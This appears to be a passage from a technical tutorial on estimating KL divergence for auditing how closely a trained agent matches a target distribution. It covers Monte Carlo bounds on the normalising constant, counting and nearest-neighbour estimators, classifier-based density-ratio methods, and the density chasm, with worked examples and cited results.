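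The purchasing agent example shows how far apart these can be. In the second column of the table, the agent buys unasked 20% of the time and the target is 1%. The third column swaps the two rates. The entries are average gradients with respect to the rate of buying unasked, so training lowers the rate when an entry is positive and raises it when an entry is negative. The last column summarises the training runs of Shah and colleagues.

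| Estimator and placement | Agent 20%, target 1% | Agent 1%, target 20% | Language model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 3.2 | −3.2 | |
| K1 in the reward | 3.2 | −3.2 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 2.0 | 16.0 | collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.2 | −19.2 | stable |

K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in the third column. When the agent produces an outcome too rarely, r is large for that outcome, so K3 penalizes it heavily and training makes it even rarer. This may well be why training collapses, although Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance. The entries for K3 in the reward and K3 in the loss add up to the true gradient in both columns, so using both together corrects the error.

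When used in the loss, K2 has a biased value but the correct gradient, the reverse of K1. In the second column's case, its value averages 0.92 nats when the true KL is 0.43, but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient, 3.2.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with four penalty strengths. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At the weakest penalty, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

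In large training runs, the samples often come from a slightly older version of the agent, and then none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient. In experiments that Shah and colleagues ran under these conditions, K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss, and both kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a KL penalty.

An auditor should therefore not infer much from a developer's statement that training included a KL penalty. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), DeepSeekMath uses K3 in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, and Kimi k1.5 uses K2. Because GRPO places K3 in the loss, its penalty follows the gradient of the target-to-agent KL for each token's distribution, even though the stated penalty is the agent-to-target KL.

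### When the normalising constant is unknown

So far the auditor could compute p*(y) itself. For a target built from a reward she can usually compute only an unnormalised version, p̃(y), such as μ(y)exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward as before. The target is p̃(y)/Z, and the KL becomes

KL(π‖p*) = E[ log( π(y) / p̃(y) ) ] + log Z

The auditor can estimate E, the average over the agent's outcomes, as in K1. This gets easier as the match improves, because a perfectly matched agent has the same ratio π/p̃ for every outcome. The constant log Z is harder to estimate. Without it, she can compare two agents that have the same target but, as with the training record, cannot tell how close either one is to that target.

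The standard way to estimate Z is importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to learn about another. The average of the weight p̃(y)/π(y) over the agent's distribution equals Z, provided that the agent can produce every outcome the target can. The auditor computes this weight for each of her N samples and takes the mean, Ẑ. This estimate is unbiased, but it can still be far too low in nearly every audit if a few very rare outcomes account for most of Z.

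Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that about exp(KL(p*‖π)) samples are enough. This is the target-to-agent KL, because the agent has to produce the outcomes typical of the target. If L is this KL and s is the usual spread of the log-ratio over the target's outcomes, then a sample of exp(L) times a modest power of e^s is enough, and exp(L) divided by such a power is too few. In their proof, the hardest quantity to estimate is the average of the constant 1, which is the same problem as estimating Z.

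In the 10,000-dimensional example, L is 50, so the auditor would need around e^50 (5 × 10^21) samples. The usual variance calculation would require e^100, far more than necessary. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same KL criterion for rare events, where it gives the same growth rates as the variance.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a short argument for the lower limit. Importance sampling represents the target by putting weights on N samples. The KL between any set of N weights and equal weights is at most log N, and it reaches this maximum when one sample has all the weight. If importance sampling is working, this KL should be close to KL(p*‖π). With a million samples, log N is 13.8 nats, so no weighting of them can represent a target that is 50 nats away.

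The spread s matters when the agent matches part of the target well and almost never produces the rest. Suppose it assigns a total probability of one in a billion to outcomes that hold half of the target's mass, and covers the other half in the right proportions. Then L is 9.7 nats, and exp(L) is only about 16,000 samples. But s is about 10 nats, and the auditor needs about a billion samples to see the neglected half once.

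### Why the estimate of KL comes out too low

When Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, log Ẑ is too low on average (Jensen's inequality). The logarithm curves downwards, so overestimates of Z raise log Ẑ by less than equally large underestimates lower it. The estimated KL includes log Ẑ as a term, so it is also too low on average, which makes the agent look closer to its target than it is.

Large overestimates of log Z are rare. Ẑ is never negative and has mean Z, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds Z by a factor of e^b or more with probability at most e^−b. The chance of overestimating log Z by 3 nats or more is therefore at most 5%. No comparable bound applies to underestimates.

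With 100 samples in the Gaussian example, the auditor would estimate the first term well but underestimate log Z by about 30 nats. She would report a KL of roughly 20 when the true value is 50. With a million samples, she would still report only about 35.

Large variation in the weights would at least warn her in that case. It will not warn her if the agent covers exactly half of the target's mass, in the right proportions, and never produces the other half. On the half it covers, π(y) = 2p*(y), so the weight p̃(y)/π(y) is Z/2 for every sample. The auditor gets Ẑ = Z/2, and her estimate of the KL is

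log(2/Z) + log(Z/2) = 0

The true value is log 2, or 0.69 nats. All the weights are equal, so the estimate has zero variance and more samples don't change it. Every statistic she can compute from the agent's outcomes is the same as it would be if the target consisted only of the covered half and the agent matched it. The sample size rule would reveal the problem, since KL(p*‖π) is infinite, but she cannot compute that divergence without knowing about the missing half.

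Importance sampling from the agent therefore works only if the agent covers the target reasonably well, which is part of what the audit is meant to test.

### Bounding log Z from below

Much of the shortfall comes from moving from the agent to the target in one step. Annealed importance sampling takes many small steps instead. The auditor chooses a series of distributions that starts with one she can sample from, such as the agent's, and ends with the target. Each distribution in between is usually proportional to a power of the first times a power of the last, with the weight shifting gradually toward the last. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) uses this method as a building block.

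She draws an outcome from the first distribution and starts with a weight of 1. At each step she does two things:

1. She multiplies the weight by the ratio of the next distribution's unnormalised probability to the current one's, both at the current outcome.
2. She changes the outcome with a random move that leaves the next distribution unchanged, meaning that an outcome drawn from that distribution would still follow it after the move.

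If the first distribution is normalised, the final weight averages exactly Z, however many steps she takes and however poor the moves are.

With 100 equal steps in the Gaussian example, the mean of each coordinate moves by 0.001 at a time, so neighbouring distributions are 0.005 nats apart. If each move produces a fresh, independent sample, the logarithm of the final weight is on average 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 nats too low, compared with 50 nats for a single jump. In practice, moves explore more slowly and can fail to reach a separate region of the target.

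The logarithm of the average weight is still a lower bound on log Z, for the same reasons as before. So the resulting KL estimate is also a lower bound, apart from the error in the first term. An auditor who wants to certify that an agent is close to its target needs an upper bound.

### Bounding log Z from above

Upper bounds are harder to get. Grosse and colleagues explain that a lower bound only requires finding places where the target has a lot of mass, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no more mass anywhere else. Agreement between methods does not show this. They mention cases where very different algorithms gave nearly the same value with high confidence and were all far from the truth.

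The solution is to run the chain backwards. The auditor starts from an exact sample of the target, goes through the distributions in reverse order, and multiplies the inverse ratios. The final weight averages 1/Z. By the same inequality, the logarithm of this weight underestimates log(1/Z) on average, so the negative of that logarithm overestimates log Z on average. In the Gaussian example, the average error is again 0.5 nats, so the two bounds are 1 nat apart on average.

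The argument fails if the starting sample comes from the agent or any other approximation to the target. If the agent covers only half of the target, a chain that starts from one of its outcomes may never visit the other half, and the supposed upper bound can lie below log Z. An exact target sample has a 50% chance of landing in the half that the agent never produces, where the auditor will see that π is zero. Ten independent target samples have less than a one in a thousand chance of all missing that half.

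Exact samples are available only in special situations. Grosse and colleagues wanted to compute the probability of a dataset under a statistical model, which requires summing over all the hidden quantities that could have produced it. They generated artificial data by drawing hidden quantities and then drawing a dataset from them, so those hidden quantities were an exact sample from the distribution they needed. The hidden quantities behind real data are unknown, and the researchers knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on the probability in that case.

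When the target is a filtered model, the auditor can generate outputs from the starting model and keep the valid ones. These are exact samples from the target, but collecting them may take a long time if valid outputs are rare.

### Applying the bounds to language models

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to text. Sequential Monte Carlo builds K texts in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, it weights every partial text, then copies those with high weights and drops the others. The product of the average weights at each position is an unbiased estimate of Z.

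Zhao and colleagues train a network, called a twist function, to predict from a partial text how much target probability its completions will have, since this cannot be determined directly. A bad twist function makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. They keep at least one copy of it among the K texts through every round of selection and generate the other texts alongside it. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

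One test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a target that keeps only stories a classifier rates more than 99% likely to be toxic. Importance sampling from the original model generally found no such story, so its lower bound was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same model brought the two bounds together with enough samples. It needed far fewer when the twist function also guided the choice of each token.

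Because Zhao and colleagues knew log Z accurately, they could measure the KL between trained models and their targets in both directions. The agent-to-target KL uses the formula above. The target-to-agent KL is the average of log(p̃/π) over exact target samples, minus log Z. They compared three training methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here minimises the agent-to-target KL. DPG minimises the target-to-agent KL. Their own contrastive method trains twist functions. Each table entry gives the agent-to-target KL, then the target-to-agent KL, in nats.

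| Task | PPO | DPG | Contrastive twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
| One-star product reviews | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Filling in text before a given ending | 19.4 / 14.1 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

For toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL divergence of the three methods in the direction it optimises and the highest in the other direction. On the infilling task, PPO had a higher divergence than DPG even in the direction PPO optimises, so an auditor cannot tell which algorithm will have the lower divergence just by knowing which direction each one minimises. DPG could learn from exact target samples on that task, whereas PPO learned only from its own outputs.

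These texts are short and come from small models, and exact target samples could be obtained in all three tasks. For infilling, they took no extra work, because any text the model writes supplies both an ending and an exact sample of what came before it. The toxic and one-star targets required generating texts and discarding most of them. With the strict 99% threshold, finding an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When Zhao and colleagues sharpened the toxic target further by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples, and without one their method gives only the lower bound.

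## Estimating KL by counting and by nearest neighbours

K1 and related estimators require the agent's probability for every sampled outcome. An auditor who has only samples must estimate the density ratio from them. She can count how often each outcome occurs if the outcomes come from a short list, or measure how close together the samples are if they are points in space.

### Counting outcomes

The plug-in estimator replaces each unknown probability in the definition of KL with an observed frequency. Suppose the target is a fair coin, the agent matches it perfectly, and the auditor watches two of the agent's flips. Half the time she sees one head and one tail, and her estimate is 0. Otherwise she sees the same face twice, and her estimate is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Her estimate averages 0.35 nats, although the true KL is 0. Chance imbalances in either direction push the estimate up, so they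 do not cancel.

With S possible outcomes and many more samples than outcomes, this bias is roughly (S − 1)/2N for an agent that matches its target. The bias is 0.005 nats after 100 flips of the coin, but about 0.57 nats for 1,000 equally likely outcomes and 1,000 samples. When the outcomes far outnumber the samples, the estimate is almost useless for judging the agent. If the target is uniform over 100-bit strings and a million samples contain no repeats, the plug-in estimate is log(2^100/10^6), or 55.5 nats, even for a perfect agent. An agent whose strings always begin with 50 zeros and are otherwise uniform would almost certainly get the same estimate, though its true KL is 34.7 nats.

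Matters get worse if the auditor knows the target only through M samples of its own. An outcome that the agent produced may be missing from the target samples, which makes the estimated ratio infinite. This has some chance of happening at any sample size, so the bias is infinite too. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, avoid the problem by adding a constant c to every target count:

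KL estimate = Σ (N_y/N) log[ (N_y/N) / ( (M_y + c)/(M + cS) ) ]

N_y and M_y count how often outcome y appears in the two samples. Suppose 20 of the purchasing agent's 100 purchases are unrequested, and none of the 100 purchases in the target sample are. With c = 1, the estimated target rate is 1/102 and the estimated KL is 0.43 nats. This is correct if the target's true rate is 1%. If the true rate is one in a million, the KL is 2.26 nats, but the auditor would usually still see no unrequested purchases in the target sample and report 0.43.

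### How many samples counting needs

Changing the formula cannot fix this, because Bu and colleagues prove that every estimator has infinite worst-case squared error at any sample size, even with only two outcomes. Their proof uses pairs of targets that produce similar samples but have very different divergences from the agent. For example, suppose the agent produces an outcome half the time, and that outcome has probability 1 in 20,000 under one target and e^−10,000 under another. A hundred samples from either target will almost certainly not include it. But the KL is about 4.3 nats for the first target and about 5,000 for the second, so any single estimate is wrong by at least about 2,500 nats for one of them.

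To get a finite error, the auditor has to assume that the density ratio π/p* never exceeds some number R. Bu and colleagues then find the minimax squared error, meaning the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. Up to a constant factor, and under some technical conditions on the sizes involved, it is

( S/(N log S) + SR/(M log S) )² + (log R)²/N + R/M

The bracketed sum is the bias, and the other two terms are variance. The first part of the bias comes from estimating the agent's frequencies and the second from estimating the target's. The second part contains R because an outcome can be R times rarer under the target than under the agent, in which case seeing it takes R times as many target samples. In the variance, (log R)²/N comes from averaging log-ratios as large as log R over the agent's samples, and R/M comes from the noise in the target counts.

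With a million possible outcomes and R = 100, the auditor needs well over 72,000 agent samples and 7 million target samples. The add-a-constant estimator needs about 14 times more of each, because its bias is larger by a factor of log S. The better estimator reduces the bias by replacing the logarithm with a polynomial for rare outcomes. If the auditor knows the target exactly, the terms with M disappear, but she still needs more than S/log S agent samples, which is about 10^28 for 100-bit strings. Grouping the outcomes makes S smaller, but it can also lower the KL, though never raise it.

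### Replacing counts with distances

The final position of a robot is a set of real numbers that will probably never occur twice, so counting fails. But nearby positions usually have similar probability densities, so the auditor can estimate the density at a point from the samples around it. This doesn't work for a list of separate outcomes, because the probability can jump from one outcome to the next.

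The k-nearest-neighbour estimator applies this idea to N agent samples and M target samples, each a point with d coordinates. For each agent sample yᵢ, the auditor does the following:

1. She finds εᵢ, the distance from yᵢ to the k-th nearest of the other agent samples.
2. The ball of radius εᵢ around yᵢ contains a fraction k/(N − 1) of those samples. Its volume is v εᵢ^d, where v depends only on d. If the density is about constant inside the ball, then it is about k / ((N − 1) v εᵢ^d).
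3. She finds νᵢ, the distance from yᵢ to the k-th nearest target sample. By the same reasoning, the target's density at yᵢ is about k / (M v νᵢ^d).
4. She divides the first density by the second. Both k and v cancel, which leaves (νᵢ/εᵢ)^d × M/(N − 1).

Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the agent's samples gives

KL estimate = (d/N) Σᵢ log(νᵢ/εᵢ) + log( M/(N − 1) )

The last term corrects for sample size, since neighbours are closer in a larger sample from the same distribution.

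Suppose the outcome is the price the purchasing agent pays. The auditor has four agent prices, 10, 11, 13 and 17 dollars, and five target prices, 4, 15, 20, 28 and 40 dollars. She uses k = 1.

| Agent price | Nearest agent price | ε | Nearest target price | ν | log(ν/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 13 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 2 | −0.69 |

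The logarithms average 0.58 and the correction is log(5/3) = 0.51, so the estimate is 1.09 nats. With so few points, this estimate is very noisy. If the target price of 15 dollars had been 14, it would have been 0.89.

With k fixed, neither density estimate converges to the true density, because each depends on only k points however large the sample is. In large samples, the logarithm of each estimate is too high on average by log k − ψ(k), where ψ is the digamma function. This is 0.58 nats for k = 1 and 0.05 for k = 10. The two errors cancel when the auditor takes the ratio, and Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú proved in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances* (2009) that the estimate converges to the true KL. An auditor who knows the target's density can use its exact value in step 3, but then only the other density's estimate has this error, so she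 has to subtract log k − ψ(k) herself. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive this version in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* for choosing between statistical models.

In a finite sample, the errors cancel fully only if the two distributions are equal. Pérez-Cruz (2008), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions*, explains that the remaining error comes from regions where the agent's samples are common and the target's are rare. The nearest target sample is then far away, so the ball around yᵢ extends into regions where the target's density is higher. The estimator therefore tends to overestimate the target's density at the outcomes an audit most needs to measure, which makes the KL estimate too low.

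### How the error grows with dimension

Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, worked out how fast the error shrinks when N and M grow together. Under their assumptions, which include a bounded density ratio, the variance falls roughly as 1/N in any number of dimensions, but the bound on the bias depends on the dimension d. If the densities end at sharp edges, the bound falls roughly as N^(−1/d), because a ball near an edge sticks out into empty space. If the densities are smooth and fade to zero, it falls roughly as N^(−2γ/(d+2)), where γ describes the tails, the regions with sparse samples. According to Zhao and Lai, γ is 1 or very close to 1 for Gaussians, and 1/2 for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

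The table shows how many times more samples the auditor needs to halve these bounds, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Sharp edges | Smooth, with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 50 | 10^15 | 67 million |

Simulations mostly agreed with the theory. For two uniform distributions, the bias fell as N to the power −1.01, −0.51 and −0.34 in one, two and three dimensions, where the theory gives −1, −1/2 and −1/3. For two Gaussians with different spreads, the bias fell faster than the bound. For two Gaussians with different means, where the density ratio has no upper limit, the variance fell more slowly than 1/N. Zhao and Lai also prove that no other method using samples alone can have a much better worst-case rate.

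The cause is geometric. If a million points are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains one point on average has sides of 0.000001 in one dimension, 0.25 in ten and 0.76 in fifty. The nearest neighbour in fifty dimensions is therefore most of the way across the space, and we have no reason to expect the density to stay constant over that distance.

The 10,000-dimensional Gaussian example, where the true KL is 50 nats, is an extreme case. The squared distance averages 20,000 between two agent outcomes and 20,100 between an agent outcome and a target outcome. Even the nearest of a million samples is only about 3% closer than average. With these averages and equal sample sizes, the formula gives (10,000/2) × log(20,100/20,000), or about 25 nats, which is half the true value. Going from 100 samples to a million barely changes the estimate.

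*Irreversibility and symmetry breaking in the creation and annihilation of defects* (2025), a physics paper on living matter, estimates KL from neighbour distances and computes a standard error in a similar way. This is good practice, but a standard error measures variance, and in high dimensions most of the error can be bias, which an error bar does not show.

*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) measured the bias on artificial images whose exact KL can be calculated. Each image is a square of black and white pixels with one white row or one white column, and random noise flips some of the pixels. The estimate of the KL between row images and column images was reliable for squares with sides of about 6 to 15 pixels (36 to 225 pixels in total). On larger squares it was too low, and the error grew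 with size. On very small squares it was far too high, probably because there are so few possible images that many samples are identical. The estimate may be reliable between these extremes partly because the two errors offset each other.

For real images, there is no exact KL to compare an estimate with. Pérez-Cruz estimated the KL between handwritten threes and twos, using images of 784 pixels, and the estimate levelled off at around 260 nats. He doubts this is the true value, partly because he had only about 7,000 images of each digit to resample from. The estimator could still detect the difference between the digits, even if it measured the size of that difference poorly. The estimate between two sets of threes stayed near zero, and 20 samples were enough to tell threes from twos.

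### When to use nearest neighbours

These estimators suit outcomes with a few continuous coordinates, such as the fingertip positions of the robot arm in Ni and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues tested several versions on Gaussians with 4, 10, 25 and 50 dimensions and up to 50,000 samples. In four dimensions, setting k to the square root of N gave reliable estimates from about 5,000 samples. All versions became less stable as the dimension increased.

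For a simulation with 25 weakly correlated coordinates, Li and colleagues estimated the KL of each coordinate separately, treating the coordinates as independent. This was enough for their purpose, finding the number of clusters in the data. This method is riskier in an audit because it misses any mismatch in how the coordinates vary together. A robot that should choose its speed and direction independently, but always goes fast when it turns left, could still match its target on each coordinate separately.

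Data with many coordinates may lie near a surface of low dimension. The auditor should then use that lower dimension as d in the formula, because the neighbour distances behave as they would in that dimension. Using the full number of coordinates gives the wrong answer. If the auditor in the price example recorded every price in three identical columns, the ratios νᵢ/εᵢ would stay the same but d would triple. Her estimate would rise from 1.09 to 2.24 nats, although the extra columns add no information. For the same reason, Aksoy and colleagues removed a redundant coordinate from a neural network's outputs before estimating KL.

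The auditor can also estimate the dimension of the surface from neighbour distances. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the ratio of each point's distance from its second-nearest neighbour to its distance from its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds 2 with probability 2^−d, which is 50% on a curve and about 0.1% in ten dimensions. The paper treats its high estimates as lower bounds because the necessary sample size grows exponentially with d. For concepts in natural images, the dimension was low enough to measure reliably. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes an alternative that converges to the right dimension under weak assumptions about the density.

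A low dimension does not help if the agent and the target lie on different surfaces. The true KL is then infinite, but the estimate is finite as long as no two samples coincide. If the agent repeats one outcome exactly, some εᵢ are zero and the formula breaks down. Aksoy and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to their samples, with a negligible effect on their estimates. But for an agent that has collapsed onto a single point, the amount of noise would determine the estimate, since halving the noise adds about d × 0.69 nats.

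Other recent work refines the choice of k and the threshold for a significant result. A larger k reduces the variance but makes the balls bigger, which usually increases the bias. Aksoy and colleagues randomly split one set of samples in two, estimate the KL between the halves, and choose the k whose average estimate is closest to the correct value of zero. They claim no guarantee for this rule, and a k that works for two equal distributions may not work for two very different ones.

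Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, estimate KL to test whether data are Gaussian. The KL from any distribution to the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance equals the difference between their entropies. The Gaussian's entropy has an exact formula, so only the data's entropy has to be estimated from neighbour distances. To set a threshold, they simulate many datasets from the fitted Gaussian and take the value that 5% of the resulting estimates exceed. In three dimensions with k = 3, the threshold is 0.13 nats for 100 samples and 0.04 for 1,000. If an auditor's target is a particular Gaussian, she can get the full agent-to-target KL by adding the fitted-Gaussian-to-target KL, which also has an exact formula.

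## Estimating KL by learning the density ratio

Nearest-neighbour estimators weight every coordinate equally, so in the 10,000-number Gaussian example, random variation hides the small, consistent shift between agent and target. A classifier can learn which features separate the two sets of outcomes, and it works on texts as well as on points in space. The auditor needs samples from both distributions, but not their probabilities.

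### From a classifier to a KL estimate

The auditor does the following:

1. She collects equal numbers of agent outcomes and target outcomes and labels each with its source.
2. She trains a network that gives each outcome y a score f(y). The predicted probability that y came from the agent is σ(f(y)) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(y))). Training maximises the average of log σ(f) over the agent's outcomes plus the average of log(1 − σ(f)) over the target's.
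3. She averages f over a fresh batch of agent outcomes. This average is her estimate of the agent-to-target KL.

*Reliable Estimation of KL Divergence using a Discriminator* (2021) gives a short proof that this works. Let t be the predicted probability at one outcome y. That outcome contributes

π(y) log t + p*(y) log(1 − t)

to the training objective, which is largest when t = π(y)/(π(y) + p*(y)). The odds t/(1 − t) then equal π(y)/p*(y), the density ratio. Since f is the logarithm of the odds, the best possible f is log π/p*, and its average over the agent's outcomes is the KL.

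Suppose the purchasing agent buys without asking 20% of the time and the target is 1%. In a balanced sample, 0.20/0.21, or 95%, of the purchases made without asking come from the agent, so the odds are 20 and f is 3.00. For purchases the agent asked about, the odds are 0.80/0.99 and f is −0.21. Averaging f over the agent's behaviour gives 0.2 × 3.00 − 0.8 × 0.21, or 0.43 nats, which is the correct KL.

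High dimensions can still make the ratio hard to learn. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) derives the best error rate that any method can guarantee at a single point. If the ratio has bounded second derivatives, halving the error takes about 6 times as many samples in one dimension, 128 times as many in ten and 134 million times as many in fifty. The average needed for KL is easier to estimate than the ratio itself, and its error can fall as 1/√N, but only if the ratio is very smooth relative to the dimension. A classifier does better than these rates when the ratio depends on a few features that it can learn, as in the Gaussian example, where the ratio depends only on the sum of the 10,000 numbers.

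### Objectives that are lower bounds on KL

Other methods choose f by maximising an estimate of the KL itself. Write E_π for an average over the agent's outcomes and E_p* for an average over the target's. The Donsker–Varadhan formula is

KL(π‖p*) = max over f of { E_π[f] − log E_p*[e^f] }

The maximum occurs when f is log π/p* plus any constant. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan formula replaces the logarithm with a simpler term:

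KL(π‖p*) = max over f of { E_π[f] − E_p*[e^(f−1)] }

Here the best f is 1 + log π/p*. The older method KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) models the ratio directly as a function r(y) that is never negative:

maximise E_π[log r] subject to E_p*[r] = 1

With exact averages, all three objectives are lower bounds on the KL for any f or r. Multiplying the target's probabilities by e^f and rescaling them to sum to one gives a reweighted target. The Donsker–Varadhan value is the true KL minus the KL from the agent to this reweighted target, which cannot be negative. KLIEP is the same calculation with r in place of the rescaled e^f, and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan value is never above the Donsker–Varadhan value for the same f. The plain average of a classifier's scores is not a lower bound, because adding 5 to every score would raise it by 5 nats. An auditor can avoid this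 by putting the classifier's f into the Donsker–Varadhan formula, where such constants cancel.

These guarantees can fail when sample averages replace exact ones. If the auditor trains and evaluates f on the same samples, a flexible network can memorise them. If it scores every sampled agent outcome 10 and every sampled target outcome 0, the Donsker–Varadhan value is 10 − log 1 = 10 nats, even when the agent matches its target perfectly.

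Fresh samples prevent memorisation, but the estimate can still be too high. In the Gaussian example, where the true KL is 50 nats, suppose f is exactly log π/p*. The average of e^f over the target is 1, but nearly all of it comes from outcomes far too rare to appear in a sample. With 100 target outcomes, the sample average is typically around e^−30, so the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is about 80 nats. With a million, it is still about 65. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimate, with its own best f, would be about 51. Importance sampling missed the same outcomes, but that made its estimate too low, at about 20 nats.

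Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, avoids averaging exponentials by writing KL as an integral of squared differences:

KL(π‖p*) = ∫₀¹ (1 − ρ) Σ (π(y) − p*(y))² / (ρπ(y) + (1 − ρ)p*(y)) dρ

For each value of ρ, the auditor can estimate the sum by least squares, using only the averages of chosen features and of their products. The result is again a lower bound if those averages are exact, but only an estimate if they come from samples. In Bach's synthetic experiments, this approach was competitive with the usual variational method, which includes the two formulas above.

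### The density chasm

In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) describe a more basic problem, which they call the density chasm. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio badly. They found that the ratio estimates usually became inaccurate once the KL exceeded about 20 nats.

The Gaussian example shows why. Let S be the sum of the 10,000 numbers in an outcome. S is around 0 for the agent and around 1,000 for the target, with a standard deviation of 100 in both cases. The true log-ratio is 50 − 0.1S. A classifier that uses this function as its score separates the outcomes at S = 500 and misclassifies about one in 3.5 million. Classifiers with the scores 25 − 0.05S and 100 − 0.2S make exactly the same decisions, but an auditor who averages their scores over the agent's outcomes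 gets 25 and 100 nats instead of the correct 50.

She can't tell from her training data which of these is right. In a sample of ordinary size, every agent outcome lies below 500 and every target outcome above it. Making the score steeper then always improves the training objective, so the slope keeps growing throughout training. Her estimate depends on when she stops and on any penalty for large scores, not on the true KL.

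Rhodes and colleagues isolated the effect with two one-dimensional Gaussians, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. With 10,000 samples, the estimated ratio was still far from correct. Their classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio, and they found its best value by grid search, so neither the model nor the optimiser caused the error. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The KL from the narrow Gaussian to the broad one is only about 13.3 nats, so an estimate below 20 nats is not automatically reliable.

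An auditor can check for a chasm by plotting two histograms of her estimated log-ratios, one for agent outcomes and one for target outcomes. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends this check for its own method, which performs poorly when the two distributions barely overlap. In the Gaussian example, the true log-ratios cluster around 50 for the agent and −50 for the target, with almost nothing in between. Histograms with such a gap indicate that the estimate is unreliable, but they do not correct it.

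### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. The auditor creates a chain of distributions p₀, p₁, …, p_m that starts at the agent and ends at the target. She trains a classifier to separate each neighbouring pair, then adds the log-ratios:

log( π(y) / p*(y) ) = Σₖ log( pₖ(y) / pₖ₊₁(y) )

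She needs only samples from the intermediate distributions, not formulas for them. For continuous outcomes, she can pair a random agent outcome y with a random target outcome z and compute √(1 − α²) y + αz, where α increases from 0 to 1 along the chain. For discrete outcomes, she can take some components from y and the rest from z.

In the Gaussian example, each blend has a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate and a mean of 0.1α. With ten equal steps, neighbouring distributions are 0.5 nats apart, and even the best classifier gets only 69% of outcomes right. These neighbours overlap so much that a wrong slope makes the classifier visibly worse, so the data determine the ratio well.

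Rhodes and colleagues found that, on a one-dimensional problem, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. They also estimated the KL for correlated Gaussians with up to 320 dimensions. The single classifier became severely inaccurate when the KL exceeded 20 nats, while telescoping recovered values as large as 80 nats.

Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, object that telescoping uses classifiers on outcomes far from their training data. To estimate the agent-to-target KL, the auditor has to evaluate every classifier in the chain at the agent's outcomes. In the ten-step Gaussian chain, the last classifier is trained only on outcomes with S around 900 or 1,000. It must then output a log-ratio of about 9.5 at outcomes where S is around 0, nine standard deviations from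 its training data. A linear score extrapolates correctly there, but a neural network may not.

Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments, and they speculated that sharing parameters among the classifiers helped. Srivastava and colleagues showed that the mismatch can be harmful, using an example with two narrow Gaussians and three intermediate distributions. Each classifier was accurate on the distributions it was trained on but inaccurate on samples from the two Gaussians, and the sum of their estimates was inaccurate there too.

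### One classifier for all the distributions

Srivastava and colleagues train a single classifier to say which of several distributions an outcome came from: the agent, the target or one of the auxiliary distributions. The network gives each outcome one score per distribution, h₁ for the agent, h₂ for the target and so on, and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. By the same argument as for two classes, the best scores satisfy

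log( π(y) / p*(y) ) = h₁(y) − h₂(y)

at every outcome that any of the distributions can produce. The auxiliary samples fill the gap between agent and target, and training covers the outcomes at which the auditor will use the ratio. The auxiliary distributions do not have to form a chain. In one dimension, a single broad distribution that overlapped both the others was enough.

The table gives the average estimates, in nats, for pairs of Gaussians whose true KL is known.

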